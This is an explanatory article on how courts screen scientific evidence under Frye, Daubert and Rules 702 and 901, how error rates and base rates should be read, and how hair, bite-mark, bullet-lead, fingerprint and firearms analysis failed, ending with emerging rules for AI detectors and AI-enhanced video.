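# AI detectors, provenance records and safety evaluations under the legal tests for scientific evidence

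## What does a court require before it hears scientific evidence?

In law, scientific evidence is evidence that a judge or jury cannot interpret without help from someone with special training, such as a blood test, an engineer's view of why a bridge fell, or a study of whether a drug harms unborn children. Lay people find it hard to check and may trust it more than they should, so many legal systems make the judge screen it before a jury hears it. The screening rules developed around medicine, chemistry and engineering. Lawyers now have to apply them to claims about artificial intelligence, particularly evidence from AI detectors, provenance records and safety evaluations.

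AI-content detectors estimate, from the content alone, whether a machine made a text, image or recording. A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that an AI system puts into what it generates. A provenance record is signed data, attached to a file, that describes how the file was made and edited. Safety evaluations are structured tests of whether an AI model has a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks, or tends to behave harmfully. None of these was designed mainly for trials, but a student may sue a university that expelled them over a detector score, and a company whose model did damage may want to show the jury the tests it passed.

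The American federal tests are the most closely argued, and they have a history that explains their slightly odd shape.

### From general acceptance to reliability

In *Frye v. United States* (1923), the D.C. Circuit held that a scientific method must have gained general acceptance in its field before a court hears evidence based on it. A jury in Washington had convicted James Alphonso Frye of second-degree murder in the early 1920s. At trial, his lawyer tried to call an expert to report the result of a "deception test", which assumed that a lie would show up in systolic blood pressure because changes in emotion affect it. The judge refused to hear the testimony. That refusal was the only point on appeal, and the appeal judges upheld it in a very short opinion.

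This test is appealing because a judge only has to find out what scientists think, without assessing the science. Its weakness is that the result depends on who counts as the "field". If the only people who practise a technique already believe in it, they will accept it whether or not it is sound. A sound new method, on the other hand, may take years to gain acceptance.

Frye dominated American courts for most of the twentieth century, until a drug case ended its use in the federal ones. Two families sued Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, claiming that Bendectin, a medicine for morning sickness, had caused their children's birth defects. Their experts relied on animal and test-tube studies, the drug's chemical resemblance to other substances, and a reanalysis of published human data. The lower courts excluded this evidence because the field did not accept it as a way of proving that a drug causes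 birth defects. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress had enacted in 1975, had displaced Frye. Rule 702, which covers expert testimony, called for "knowledge" and did not mention general acceptance. The Court required trial judges to ensure that scientific testimony is "not only relevant, but reliable".

The justices suggested some questions for the purpose. The committee that looks after the federal rules later set them out as five, in a note of 2000 that stands beside Rule 702 in the U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence* (2023):

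1. Can anyone test the technique or theory, and has anyone done so?
2. Has it gone through peer review and publication?
3. What is its known or potential rate of error?
4. Do standards exist to control how people use it, and does anyone maintain them?
5. Does the relevant scientific community generally accept it?

The last question was the entire test under Frye. Lawyers call the five questions the Daubert factors. The Court said they are not a checklist, so a method can fail one and still pass overall. Some factors do not apply to some kinds of expertise, and judges may add others. The committee's note lists several additions from the case law, including whether the experts did their research independently of the lawsuit, whether they dealt with obvious alternative explanations, and whether they were as careful as they would be in their ordinary work.

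The families in Daubert still lost after the Supreme Court sent their case back to the Ninth Circuit. That court found it was "not enough" under Daubert for their experts to offer good credentials, firm opinions and their own word that the work was sound.

Two later cases clarified what "reliable" means. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed PCBs, toxic chemicals that had contaminated the fluid in the transformers he worked on. His experts cited studies in which infant mice developed tumours after massive doses, but Joiner was an adult human with a far smaller exposure and a different cancer. In *Daubert*, the Court had told judges to assess methods and not conclusions, but it now accepted that the two are hard to separate. A judge may decide that there is "simply too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered". The same gap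 arises when someone tests a system on one kind of material and then testifies about another. For example, a detector's accuracy on news articles is weak evidence of its accuracy on legal contracts.

*Kumho Tire* (1999) concerned an expert who was not a scientist. A rear tire on Patrick Carmichael's minivan blew out, one passenger died, and the survivors sued the manufacturer. Their expert, Dennis Carlson, had a master's degree in mechanical engineering and had worked at Michelin for ten years. He reasoned that when a tread separates from the body of a tire, the usual cause is either a defect or abuse from running the tire overloaded or underinflated. He looked for four signs he attributed to such abuse, and if he found fewer than two, he concluded that the tire was defective. On this tire he found traces of all four but judged each too slight to count. He could not say whether the tire had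 travelled more than 10,000 miles or more than 50,000. He formed his first opinion from photographs and did not inspect the tire until the morning of his first deposition.

The trial judge excluded a tire expert's testimony, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that decision in *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999). The Court held that the judge's gatekeeping duty covers all expert testimony, technical as well as scientific, and that a judge may use the Daubert factors wherever they are reasonable measures of reliability. Nobody denied that a good tire engineer can often recognise abuse by look and touch. The question was whether this expert could use his method to tell what had happened to this particular tire. His method relied on very fine distinctions. Nothing in the record indicated that others in the industry drew them, and no published work supported his approach. A court need not admit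 an opinion connected to the data "only by the ipse dixit of the expert", or the expert's bare word. The opinion also addressed a weakness in the Frye test, which is that general acceptance proves little where the discipline itself is unreliable. Justice Breyer gave astrology and necromancy as examples.

Under these cases, an appeal court may overturn a trial judge's ruling on an expert only for abuse of discretion, a standard that covers both how the judge tests reliability and what the judge concludes. Two judges can therefore reach opposite rulings on the same method, and both rulings can survive appeal. Dellefave (2026), a litigator summarising the new AI chapter of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a standard handbook for federal judges, expects no landmark ruling that settles AI evidence the way DNA analysis was settled. AI systems differ in their algorithms and training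 data, and it is often unclear whether to test the sensor, the algorithm, the data or the whole system.

### Rule 702 and the burden of proof

The committee wrote the reliability requirement into Rule 702 itself in 2000 and sharpened it in December 2023. A qualified expert may now testify only if the party offering the testimony, the proponent, shows the court that four things are more likely than not:

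- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury to understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it is the product of reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The main change was the addition of the phrase "more likely than not." This standard, which lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence, had always applied, but many judges had been admitting expert testimony and leaving the jury to decide whether the data were sufficient or the method properly used. In its 2023 note, the committee called those rulings "an incorrect application" of the rules. The other change was to the final requirement, which now covers the expert's opinion as well as the procedure. An expert who uses a sound method but claims more than it can support does not satisfy the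 rule.

Concern about forensic testimony partly prompted the 2023 amendment. In *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, the committee's reporter recalls that Eric Lander, who was co-chairing a review of forensic evidence for the president's science advisers, asked for a committee note setting standards for such testimony. A note can only accompany an actual amendment, so Lander asked whether the committee could "change a comma". The eventual note says that forensic experts should not claim absolute certainty if their method is subjective, and that the judge should, where possible, receive an estimate of the method's error rate, based where appropriate on studies of how often it gives accurate results.

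Three of the rule's limits matter for AI evidence. It sets no maximum error rate; the acceptable rate depends on the case and on the expert's claim. It requires the proponent to show that the expert's opinion is reliable, not that it is correct, so two experts with opposite conclusions can both testify. It also does not oblige the judge to make any finding of reliability if the other side fails to object, so weak evidence can get in because nobody on the opposing side knew enough to challenge it. When the committee reviewed the case law in 2000, it found that rejection of experts was the exception.

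These requirements concern *admissibility*, which is whether the judge lets the fact-finder (the jury, or the judge in a trial without one) hear the evidence at all. *Weight* is how much the fact-finder should believe the evidence once it is admitted. If an expert has enough studies to support an opinion but has not read every one that exists, the omission affects only the weight of the opinion, and the opposing lawyer can raise it in cross-examination. The jury should never hear an opinion that the expert has too few studies to support. Daubert lists the traditional remedies for "shaky but admissible evidence" as cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful instructions to the jury.

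### The lower bar of Rule 901

Much evidence is not tested under Rule 702, because no expert presents it. A photograph, a letter or a voicemail has to satisfy Rule 901, the authentication rule in the U.S. Code's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2011). The party offering the item needs evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that it is what the party says it is. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the item genuine, and the jury then decides whether it is.

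The rule's examples show how little this can take. A witness who was there may say that the item is what it appears to be. Anyone who has heard a person speak, at any time, may identify that person's voice on a recording. For machines, the proponent can describe a process or system and show that it "produces an accurate result"; the original committee note gives X-rays and computers as examples. This last route seems closer to Rule 702 because it involves accuracy, but the judge still asks only whether a jury could reasonably be satisfied.

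Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains the difference through Rule 104, which governs how judges decide preliminary questions. Under Rule 104(a), which covers most admissibility questions, including those under Rule 702, the judge must find the fact more likely than not. The looser test applies under Rule 104(b), which covers evidence whose relevance depends on some further fact, such as whether a document is genuine. Judges have sometimes confused the two standards. In May 2026 the committee voted unanimously to recommend publishing amendments that would write the stricter standard into 104(a) and restate the looser one as a general test of relevance. It also kept working on a separate rule for AI output offered without an expert.

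Because these standards differ, a recording can be easier to authenticate than to challenge with an AI detector. Someone who offers a recorded phone call can authenticate it through a friend who recognises the speaker's voice. Someone who wants an expert to testify, based on a detector, that the call is fake must satisfy all of Rule 702. The friend may be sincere but wrong, since a good imitation can fool friends too. Dellefave similarly argues that an authenticating witness may be unable to recognise a deepfake (a convincing synthetic recording or image), and that the fake can even influence what the witness remembers.

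### Other courts

The federal rules do not bind state courts. Many states have moved towards the Daubert approach, but *Frye's Backstory* (2014) describes general acceptance as still the law in some jurisdictions, and several states, including New York, Pennsylvania and Illinois, have kept a version of it. In those states, the argument over a new AI tool would be largely about which experts count as its field.

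According to Open University teaching material, courts in England and Wales long treated reliability as a question of weight rather than admissibility, and so let in some pseudoscience. The Law Commission criticised this in 2011 and the government declined to legislate, but practice directions from the judiciary now address many of the same concerns. Criminal courts there require expert evidence to have a "sufficiently reliable scientific basis" (quoted in Ward, *Explaining and trusting expert evidence*), and the directions tell judges to consider the quality of the data and the validity of the method (reproduced in ABC Food Law, *Expert Evidence*). Amendments announced in Carr (2025), *Fourth Amendment to the Criminal Practice Directions 2023*, also require experts to disclose any authoritative warning relevant to their report. In *R. v. Mohan* (1994), Canada's Supreme Court required expert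 evidence to be relevant, necessary and given by a qualified witness. It later drew on the Daubert questions for novel science, and it has judges weigh the value of the testimony against its risks.

### What an error rate means

The error rate is the Daubert factor people most often misread, and a single "accuracy" figure leaves out most of what a court needs. A test can make two kinds of error. The *false positive rate* is the share of cases without the feature that the test wrongly flags. The *false negative rate* is the share of cases with the feature that the test misses. For an AI-text detector, a false positive is human-written text that the software labels as AI-generated.

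A jury can't work out from a detector's false positive and false negative rates alone how likely it is that a flagged essay came from a machine. That also depends on the *base rate*, which is how common the feature being tested for is in the population. If a hypothetical detector with a false positive rate of 2% and a false negative rate of 10% checked 1,000 essays, 50 of them written by an AI, it would flag 45 of those 50 and 19 of the 950 that people wrote. About 70% of the 64 flags would be correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 essays had come from an AI, fewer than a third of the same detector's flags would be correct.

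The usual way to separate what the test contributes from what was known beforehand is the *likelihood ratio*: how much more probable the result is if the claim is true than if it is false. For a flag from this detector it is 90% divided by 2%, or 45. Bayes' rule, a standard theorem of probability, then gives

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not. With 50 AI essays and 950 human ones, the prior odds are 1 to 19. Multiply by 45 and the posterior odds are 45 to 19, the same 70% as before. With prior odds of 1 to 1 the same flag would give 45 to 1, or nearly 98%.

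In a trial, the expert can measure the likelihood ratio, but the fact-finder must judge the prior odds, which depend on everything else in the case, such as the student's earlier drafts or a motive to cheat. An expert who says "the false positive rate is 2%, so there is a 98% chance that a machine wrote this" has confused the probability that human writing is flagged with the probability that flagged writing is human. Under the 2023 wording of Rule 702, that is a good ground for excluding the opinion, since the method does not support it.

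The rates themselves come from trials of limited size, and here a perfect score is less impressive than it looks. Suppose testers run a detector on 100 genuine recordings and it wrongly flags none. If its true false positive rate is *p*, the chance of a clean run over *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Statisticians ask how large *p* could be before a clean run became a less than 5% fluke. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving gives, for small *p*, very nearly

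*p* = 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So zero errors in 100 trials is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of about 3%. A single error among the hundred would raise the ceiling to nearly 5%.

The upper bound on the false positive rate also limits the likelihood ratio. If that rate could be as high as 3%, the test supports a ratio of only about 33 at that confidence level, even if the detector never misses a fake. To support a claim of one false positive in a thousand, testers would need about 3,000 genuine recordings, and the detector would have to classify all of them correctly. The trials must also be independent. If errors tend to cluster by speaker, 3,000 clips from ten people are much closer to ten independent trials than to 3,000.

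## How did unreliable forensic techniques get into court, and what exposed them?

Forensic examiners compare traces from a crime scene with samples from a suspect, such as a hair with a hair, a wound with a set of teeth, or a bullet with a box of ammunition. For most of the twentieth century, American courts heard these comparisons without learning how often examiners got them wrong. From the late 1980s, DNA analysis provided an independent check on whether an examiner had pointed to the right person. By 2016, DNA tests had cleared 342 convicted defendants. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), traced many of those convictions partly to experts who had confidently told juries that similar hairs, bullets, bite marks or shoe treads implicated the defendant. Eric Lander, whose request helped prompt the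 2023 amendment of Rule 702, led the report's working group.

### Microscopic hair comparison

When investigators found a hair on a victim, an examiner compared it under a microscope with the suspect's hair and judged whether they looked alike. A resemblance is modest evidence, since many people have similar hair and nobody has measured how many. FBI examiners often overstated this evidence to juries. Some said or implied that the hair could only have come from the defendant, and some put a probability on the match. Others cited how many cases they had worked and how many matches they had made, although those totals don't measure the strength of a match. Hairs are not distinctive enough to be tied to a single person without DNA, according to the investigative news outlet Wisconsin Watch (2017).

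The best-known probability came from a 1974 study. An examiner named Gaudette scored 861 head hairs from 100 people and reported only nine pairs that he could not tell apart in some 370,000 comparisons, a rate of less than 1 in 40,000. But he knew that the hairs came from different people, which gave him a reason to keep looking until he found a difference. He also did not compare hairs from the same head, so the study did not test whether an examiner who almost never declares a match will declare one when he should. In 1990, two scientists at the Canadian police laboratory ran a similar study with two examiners and recorded no false matches. However, the examiners agreed on a match for only two of the 15 pairs that came from the same head.

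DNA gave a more direct check on hair comparison. Houck and Budowle (2002), in *Correlation of microscopic and mitochondrial DNA analysis of hairs*, reviewed 170 hair examinations from the FBI laboratory's files. Examiners had reported an association in 80 of them, and mitochondrial DNA, which a hair shaft usually still contains, ruled out nine of the 80. They saw this as support for using the microscope and DNA together. The Justice Department later cited the study in defence of hair comparison, noting that DNA testing had agreed with about 88% of the associations. PCAST instead concluded from it that when an FBI examiner reported two hairs as indistinguishable, they came from different people about one time in nine.

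That figure approximates how often a reported match is wrong, which is what a juror wants to know. It is not a false positive rate, because the study did not record how many hairs from different people the examiners correctly told apart. The figure is probably too low, because maternal relatives share mitochondrial DNA, so some of the remaining 71 hairs may also have come from someone else.

The FBI began to review its hair examiners' testimony in 2012, after DNA had exonerated three men whom three different examiners had helped to convict. The bureau, the Justice Department and two defence organisations announced the first results in the Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors in at least 90%* (2015). The government had reviewed about 500 of the nearly 3,000 cases it had identified. In 268 of those 500, an examiner had testified against the defendant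 at trial, and in 257 of the 268 the testimony contained erroneous statements. Of 28 FBI examiners, 26 had made erroneous statements in testimony or in laboratory reports. At least 35 of the defendants received death sentences, and the reviewers found errors in 33 of their cases. By then the states had executed nine of the 35, and five others had died on death row.

These numbers measure how often examiners overstated their evidence, not how often they matched the wrong person, since an examiner could exaggerate the value of a hair that was the defendant's. The review also left out state and local laboratories, although the FBI had trained several hundred of their examiners in two-week courses that used some of the same flawed language. In January 2016, a Massachusetts judge vacated George Perrot's conviction, partly because the FBI had acknowledged its errors.

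### Bite marks

A dentist who matches a bite mark to a suspect assumes that people's front teeth differ enough to tell them apart and that skin records the differences. A much-cited 1984 paper claimed to have settled the first point, declaring human dentition "unique beyond any reasonable doubt". The researchers took 12 measurements from each of 397 bites in wax, assumed without evidence that the measurements were unrelated, and multiplied the probabilities to get a chance of less than one in six trillion that two bites would agree completely. They never compared the bites with each other. In 2010 another team compared laser scans of 344 dental casts and found 32 five-tooth matches, although the earlier model implied less than a one-in-a-million chance of finding even one.

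The assumption about skin also failed when tested. Researchers made bites of known origin in pigs and human cadavers and found that the skin stretched so much and so unpredictably that the same teeth left different marks each time.

Few people had tried to measure how often the dentists were right, and those who did found many errors. In 1975, two examiners tried to match photographs of bites in pigskin to the teeth of 24 volunteers. They got 28% wrong with photographs taken just after the bite and 84% wrong with photographs taken a day later. In 2010, researchers used a biting machine to mark live pigs with the teeth of three people, then gave examiners dental models for only two of them, plus a third, unrelated model. For bites made with the missing set of teeth, board-certified dentists still named one of the three models 17% of the time.

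The American Board of Forensic Odontology, the specialists' own body, showed its certified analysts photographs of 100 injuries and first asked whether there was enough evidence to judge if each was a human bite. The 38 who finished agreed unanimously on only four of the 100. In a similar Australian study, the most experienced dentists tended to differ most widely.

PCAST concluded that bitemark analysis was far from valid and advised the government not to spend much money trying to fix it. The Texas Forensic Science Commission had already recommended a moratorium on its use in criminal trials. *Bitemark Analysis* (Sauerwein, Butler and colleagues, 2023), the final federal review, written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), found no adequate support for the claims that teeth are unique and that their pattern transfers accurately to skin, or for the techniques used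 to interpret the marks.

### Bullet lead

Bullet-lead analysis failed even though its chemistry was sound. An examiner can't compare a bullet with test shots if police have no gun or the bullet is too mangled to show barrel marks. From the 1960s, the FBI offered chemical analysis for such cases. Its chemists measured traces of seven elements, including arsenic, antimony and copper, in the crime-scene bullet and in the suspect's cartridges. If the amounts were statistically indistinguishable, the examiner testified that the bullets probably came from the same "source".

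In 2002 the FBI asked for an outside review of its bullet-lead analysis, which the National Research Council published as *Forensic Analysis* (2004). The committee found the instruments the best available and the choice of elements appropriate, but the meaning of a match was a problem. Bullet makers buy recycled lead, mostly from old car batteries, and bullets from one uniform batch of it are chemically indistinguishable. A single batch can yield 12,000 to 35 million small-calibre bullets, enough to fill 240 to 700,000 boxes of 50. Makers also add scrap to the melt at irregular times and mix bullets in storage bins, and the FBI's own researchers had found single boxes with as many as 14 distinct compositions. Since bullets from the same box can differ and matching bullets may have been bought separately by strangers, the committee told experts not to mention boxes at all.

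The FBI claimed that its comparison procedure would produce a false match only once in 2,500. Even if that were right, a jury still would not know how many other people in the area had bullets from the same batch. Nobody could work that out, because the distribution data either did not exist or were trade secrets. This is the "analytical gap" of *Joiner*, here between good data and an unsupported opinion. In its first response to the committee, the FBI stressed that about 50 peer-reviewed publications supported the basis of the technique. A method can evidently do well on *Daubert*'s peer-review question while the step that matters most to the verdict goes unexamined.

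The FBI suspended the bullet test after the committee reported. In early 2005 a New Jersey appeals court rejected the technique and reversed a murder conviction. Post (2005), in *FBI bullet test misses target*, wrote that hundreds of other cases could follow. The FBI dropped the test permanently that September. Sniffen (2005), in *FBI Drops Controversial Bullet Tests*, reported that the bureau was notifying 300 agencies that had received positive matches, though it had not determined that any of the results were wrong.

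### The reports of 2009 and 2016

Congress had meanwhile ordered a study of the whole field, which the National Research Council published in 2009 as *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*. Its committee concluded that prosecutors were introducing much forensic evidence, including bite marks and firearm identifications, "without any meaningful scientific validation, determination of error rates, or reliability testing". The committee blamed fragmented laboratories, uneven training and a shortage of good research rather than a few rogue analysts. It also noted that many of the techniques had begun as rough aids to investigators. A detective can reasonably follow a weak clue, since other evidence will confirm or refute it, but the same clue does more harm when an expert presents it to a jury as a finding.

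In 2015 President Obama asked his science advisers, PCAST, what else was needed. In its answer, PCAST distinguished two kinds of validity. *Foundational validity* means that empirical studies have shown a method to be repeatable (the same examiner gets the same answer again), reproducible (different examiners get the same answer) and accurate, at measured levels that suit its purpose. *Validity as applied* means that the examiner in a particular case could use the method properly, did so, and kept within its limits when reporting the result. PCAST matched the first to Rule 702's requirement of reliable principles and methods, and the second to its requirement that the expert apply them reliably.

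The evidence needed to establish foundational validity depends on the kind of method. Scientists can check each step of an objective method, such as DNA analysis of a sample from one person, separately. The important steps of a subjective method happen in the examiner's head, so the only way to evaluate it is a *black-box study*, in which researchers give many examiners many samples whose true origin the researchers know, and count the wrong answers. PCAST wanted more than one group to run such studies, with no stake in the outcome and with the analysis fixed in advance. It said that a false positive rate should certainly be below 5%, and perhaps much lower. Professional experience, certification and codes of ethics could not replace this evidence.

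By that standard, DNA analysis passed for samples from one person or a simple mixture of two people. Software for analyzing more complex mixtures passed only within narrow limits. Fingerprint analysis passed, with a warning about its error rate. Firearms analysis fell short because it had only one suitable study. Bite-mark analysis failed, as did attempts to match a shoeprint to one particular shoe.

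### Fingerprints and the upper limit

Fingerprint examiners had made the boldest claims. In 1984 the Justice Department called the method "infallible", and examiners commonly testified that the method itself had an error rate of zero because any mistake would be the examiner's. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit put the bureau's error rate at one in 11 million cases.

In 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid, and an FBI examiner matched a fingerprint from the scene to Brandon Mayfield, an American in Oregon, with "100 percent certainty". Spanish authorities could not confirm the match. The FBI held Mayfield for two weeks before accepting that the match was wrong. Reviewers found that after seeing some similarities, the examiner went back to the blurred print and reinterpreted five of its original seven points to fit Mayfield's fingerprint. A second examiner, who knew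 the first one's conclusion, confirmed it.

After the 2009 report, FBI scientists and outside collaborators properly tested fingerprint comparison. They used 744 pairs of prints, 520 from the same finger and 224 from different ones. They made the different-finger pairs hard by picking close look-alikes from a database of 58 million people's prints. Each of 169 examiners judged about 100 pairs, and together they made six false identifications.

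Those six errors have produced several different rates. Examiners made 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers in which they thought the crime-scene print was good enough to identify someone. Six out of 4,083 is about 0.15%, which the researchers reported as 0.1%. In 455 of these comparisons, the examiner reached no conclusion. PCAST left them out, because the evidence a jury hears against a defendant nearly always comes from an examiner who did reach one. Six out of the remaining 3,628 is 0.17%, or 1 in 604. PCAST recommended that jurors hear a third rate, 1 in 306.

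With six errors in 3,628 comparisons, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is 0.33%, or 1 in 306. At that rate, the expected number of errors would be 11.8, and six or fewer would happen only about 5% of the time. The ceiling of about 3/*n* for a study with no errors is the same kind of limit. PCAST preferred the limit to the observed rate because the danger in court is understating how often a method implicates the wrong person.

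The ratio of the upper confidence limit to the observed error rate depends mostly on how many errors the study found. With six errors, the limit is about twice the observed rate. The Miami-Dade police's own study recorded 42 errors in 995 conclusive comparisons, so its limit was less than a third higher than the observed rate.

| Study | False positives / conclusive comparisons | Observed rate | Upper 95% limit |
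|---|---|---|---|
| Small fingerprint pilot, 2009 | 0 / 14 | 0 | 1 in 5 |
| FBI fingerprint study, 2011 | 6 / 3,628 | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
| Miami-Dade fingerprint study, 2014 | 42 / 995 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |
| The same, without presumed clerical errors | 7 / 960 | 1 in 137 | 1 in 73 |
| Ames firearms study, 2014 | 22 / 1,443 | 1 in 66 | 1 in 46 |

The limit accounts only for sampling error. The FBI and Miami-Dade rates differ by a factor of 25, far more than chance could explain, so the examiners, the prints or the procedures must have differed. The Miami-Dade researchers thought 35 of their 42 errors were probably clerical. PCAST refused to drop them, because researchers who discard errors after seeing them can get almost any rate they want, and because a clerical error can also put someone in prison. The calculation also assumes that comparisons are independent, but in the firearms study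 five of the 218 examiners made 20 of the 22 false identifications. Examiners in all of these studies knew they were being tested, so PCAST warned that the rate in real cases might be higher.

The FBI team retested 75 of its examiners about seven months later. When examiners again saw comparisons on which they had made false identifications, none repeated the error. This suggests that the original errors were mostly slips that a second examiner might catch if they did not know the first one's answer.

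The FBI study's 0.1% error rate is the share of different-source pairs that examiners wrongly matched. NIJ, the Justice Department's research institute, misdescribed it as one error in every 1,000 times examiners decided that two prints came from the same source. That second figure also depends on the base rate, meaning the share of compared pairs that come from the same source.

In 2016, PCAST could find only two properly designed fingerprint studies. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025) has since added another. It used prints returned by searches of the FBI's current database and had 156 examiners judge 100 pairs each. To and Cuellar (2026) point out in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* that the researchers made the responses public, so outsiders can recalculate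 the rates.

### How should a study count "inconclusive"?

How unanswered questions are treated matters little for the FBI's fingerprint study, which had few of them, but it matters a great deal for firearms. Firearms examiners compare the marks that a gun leaves on bullets and cartridge cases. They may answer that the marks came from the same gun or from different guns, or that the comparison is inconclusive. The Ames Laboratory, a government research centre with no ties to the police, ran the study in the last row of the table. Examiners in that study judged 2,178 pairs from different guns. They correctly eliminated 1,421, wrongly matched 22, and called 735 inconclusive.

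| How to treat the 735 inconclusives | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as acceptable answers | 22 / 2,178 | 1.0% |
| Leave them out | 22 / 1,443 | 1.5% |
| Count them as errors | 757 / 2,178 | 34.8% |

The case for the first row is that "inconclusive" is often the honest answer. A fragment may carry too little detail, and nobody goes to prison because an examiner declined to decide. Some statisticians argue for something like the third row, at least where the marks were clear enough for a correct elimination. They reason that an examiner who can't exclude the wrong gun has failed to do the job and may have deprived a defendant of evidence in his favour. The third row is still hard to accept as a false positive rate, because it counts declining to answer as a false accusation.

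PCAST left inconclusive answers out of its error rates and gave an extreme example to show why. If a method produced 990 inconclusive answers and 10 false matches in 1,000 trials, counting the inconclusive answers would give an error rate of 1%, even though every conclusion the examiners reached was wrong.

Something similar happened in an FBI firearms test, although the examiners made no false matches. They called 97% of the 704 comparisons between different guns inconclusive. The most generous count gives them a perfect score, but they reached only 18 actual conclusions, all correct, which is compatible with an error rate of about 15%. Leaving inconclusives out is also flawed, because examiners being tested can call any hard-looking pair inconclusive and so avoid mistakes they might make in a real case, with a detective waiting. Reporting all three counts, with the pairs sorted by difficulty,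 would be most informative.

A study's design can also leave out the hard decisions. In four older firearms studies, the right gun was always among the choices, so an examiner only had to pick the closest match. Examiners made two errors in more than 10,000 answers and almost never said "inconclusive". In a study where two of the 15 samples came from a gun not among the choices, the error rate for those samples was about 100 times higher.

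### The reply from prosecutors and examiners, and what courts did

Attorney General Loretta Lynch announced that the Justice Department would not adopt PCAST's recommendations. Kaminar, writing for the association of Texas prosecutors, lists other objections. The FBI called PCAST's criteria "subjectively derived" and said PCAST had ignored published studies that met them. The federal firearms bureau complained that PCAST had not addressed studies the bureau had submitted, and crime laboratory directors also criticised the methodology.

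The objection about the criteria has some force. Requiring two studies rather than one to establish a method is a judgment call, and firearms analysis had only one. The complaint about ignored studies is weaker, at least for firearms, because PCAST explained why it set the older tests aside. The Justice Department also asked it to consider a new study using guns in general circulation. PCAST answered that most of the comparisons were between guns of different makes, which are much easier to tell apart, and that nobody had reported the results for guns of the same make separately. In an addendum, PCAST maintained that the only way to validate a subjective method is to test how often examiners get the right answer.

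The department also argued that if a second examiner checks every fingerprint match, the chance that both make the same mistake is the product of their error rates, which would turn 1 in 24 into 1 in 576. The multiplication works only if the two examiners' errors are unrelated, and prints that mislead one examiner are likely to mislead the other. In Miami-Dade, second examiners checked 15 of the 42 false matches and confirmed none. That is encouraging, but PCAST thought 15 too few to estimate the benefit.

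The Justice Department's defence of hair comparison was less convincing. Its supporting document called associating a hair with the wrong person a "limitation of the science" rather than an error. But an expert who tells a jury that two hairs are indistinguishable expects the jury to act on it, and if the hairs came from different people, a juror who does so will be wrong whichever term is used.

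PCAST left the question of admissibility to judges, who have mostly kept admitting fingerprint and firearms testimony while sometimes restricting how examiners word it. Maryland's highest court went further than most in *Abruquah v. State* (2023). It held, four to three, that a trial judge should not have let a firearms examiner testify without qualification that crime-scene bullets came from the defendant's gun, though the studies could support testimony that the marks were consistent with that gun. Courts are still overturning bite-mark convictions. In April 2025 a Louisiana judge threw out the murder conviction of Jimmie Duncan, who had been on death row since the late 1990s after a trial that included bite-mark testimony.

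### Five causes that recur

1. Courts admitted techniques because earlier courts had. Many of the precedents for comparison methods, including bite marks, date from before anyone had looked for the problems. Judges can do better: in 1989 a New York court excluded early DNA evidence because laboratories had no validated rules for declaring a match, and scientists responded by developing the methods that made DNA the standard for everything else.

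2. Nobody had tested examiners on samples with known answers. Police had used fingerprints for about a century before the FBI's study of 2011. Casework could not fill the gap, since an examiner in a real case seldom finds out whether the answer was right, and a conviction may only show that the jury believed the examiner.

3. Examiners claimed more certainty than their data could support. The FBI's "100 percent" in the Mayfield case is the plainest example. Firearms examiners have testified that a bullet came from one weapon "to the exclusion of every other firearm in the world", which no study could establish.

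4. Examiners judged their own field. In 1978, Gaudette asked three trainees to match hairs and they declared six matches, three of them wrong. He and another experienced examiner then looked again at one trainee's mistakes. Each of them ruled out one of two wrong hairs, but they chose opposite ones. The Justice Department's 2016 defence of hair comparison nonetheless reported that trainee as having made one error, when he had made three. In a 1983 paper another hair examiner simply stated that she had scored "100 percent accuracy" on a test of herself.

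5. Correction came slowly, and often because outsiders pushed. The FBI had done bullet-lead examinations in about 2,500 cases by the time it stopped. It wrote to the agencies concerned in 2005, but only after the Washington Post, CBS News and the Innocence Project had dug out trial transcripts did the FBI (2007) ask prosecutors to send in testimony for review. Hair took longer. The FBI's own scientists published the DNA results in 2002, and the first findings about what its examiners had told juries came out 13 years later.

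## What rules are being written for evidence produced by a machine?

Hair, bite-mark and bullet-lead examiners had to testify, so a lawyer who knew the studies could ask about their errors. A machine's conclusion can reach a jury without such a witness. Rule 702 governs expert testimony, so an expert who relies on an AI system has to persuade the judge that the system is reliable. But it is unclear whether the rule applies when a police officer runs a photograph through facial-recognition software and tells the jury which name came back, because the officer is not giving an expert opinion. Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules, describes a witness who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. A university administrator who pastes an essay into an AI detector and reads out the score is in the same position.

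When Rule 702 does not apply, machine-generated evidence mainly has to meet the much lower standard of Rule 901. Sometimes a written certificate can even replace the witness who ran the machine, as with other self-authenticating digital records.

In *Washington v. Puloka* (2024), the judge could apply Washington's version of the Frye test to an AI-enhanced video because an expert was vouching for it. Joshua Puloka faced murder charges over a shooting outside a bar near Seattle. His lawyers wanted to show the jury a bystander's phone video that a videographer had sharpened with commercial AI software. The enhanced version had about 16 times as many pixels as the original, and the software had predicted what the extra ones should look like. The videographer did not know what footage the developers had used to train it. The judge took forensic video analysts as the relevant field, found that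 they had not accepted the technique, and excluded the video.

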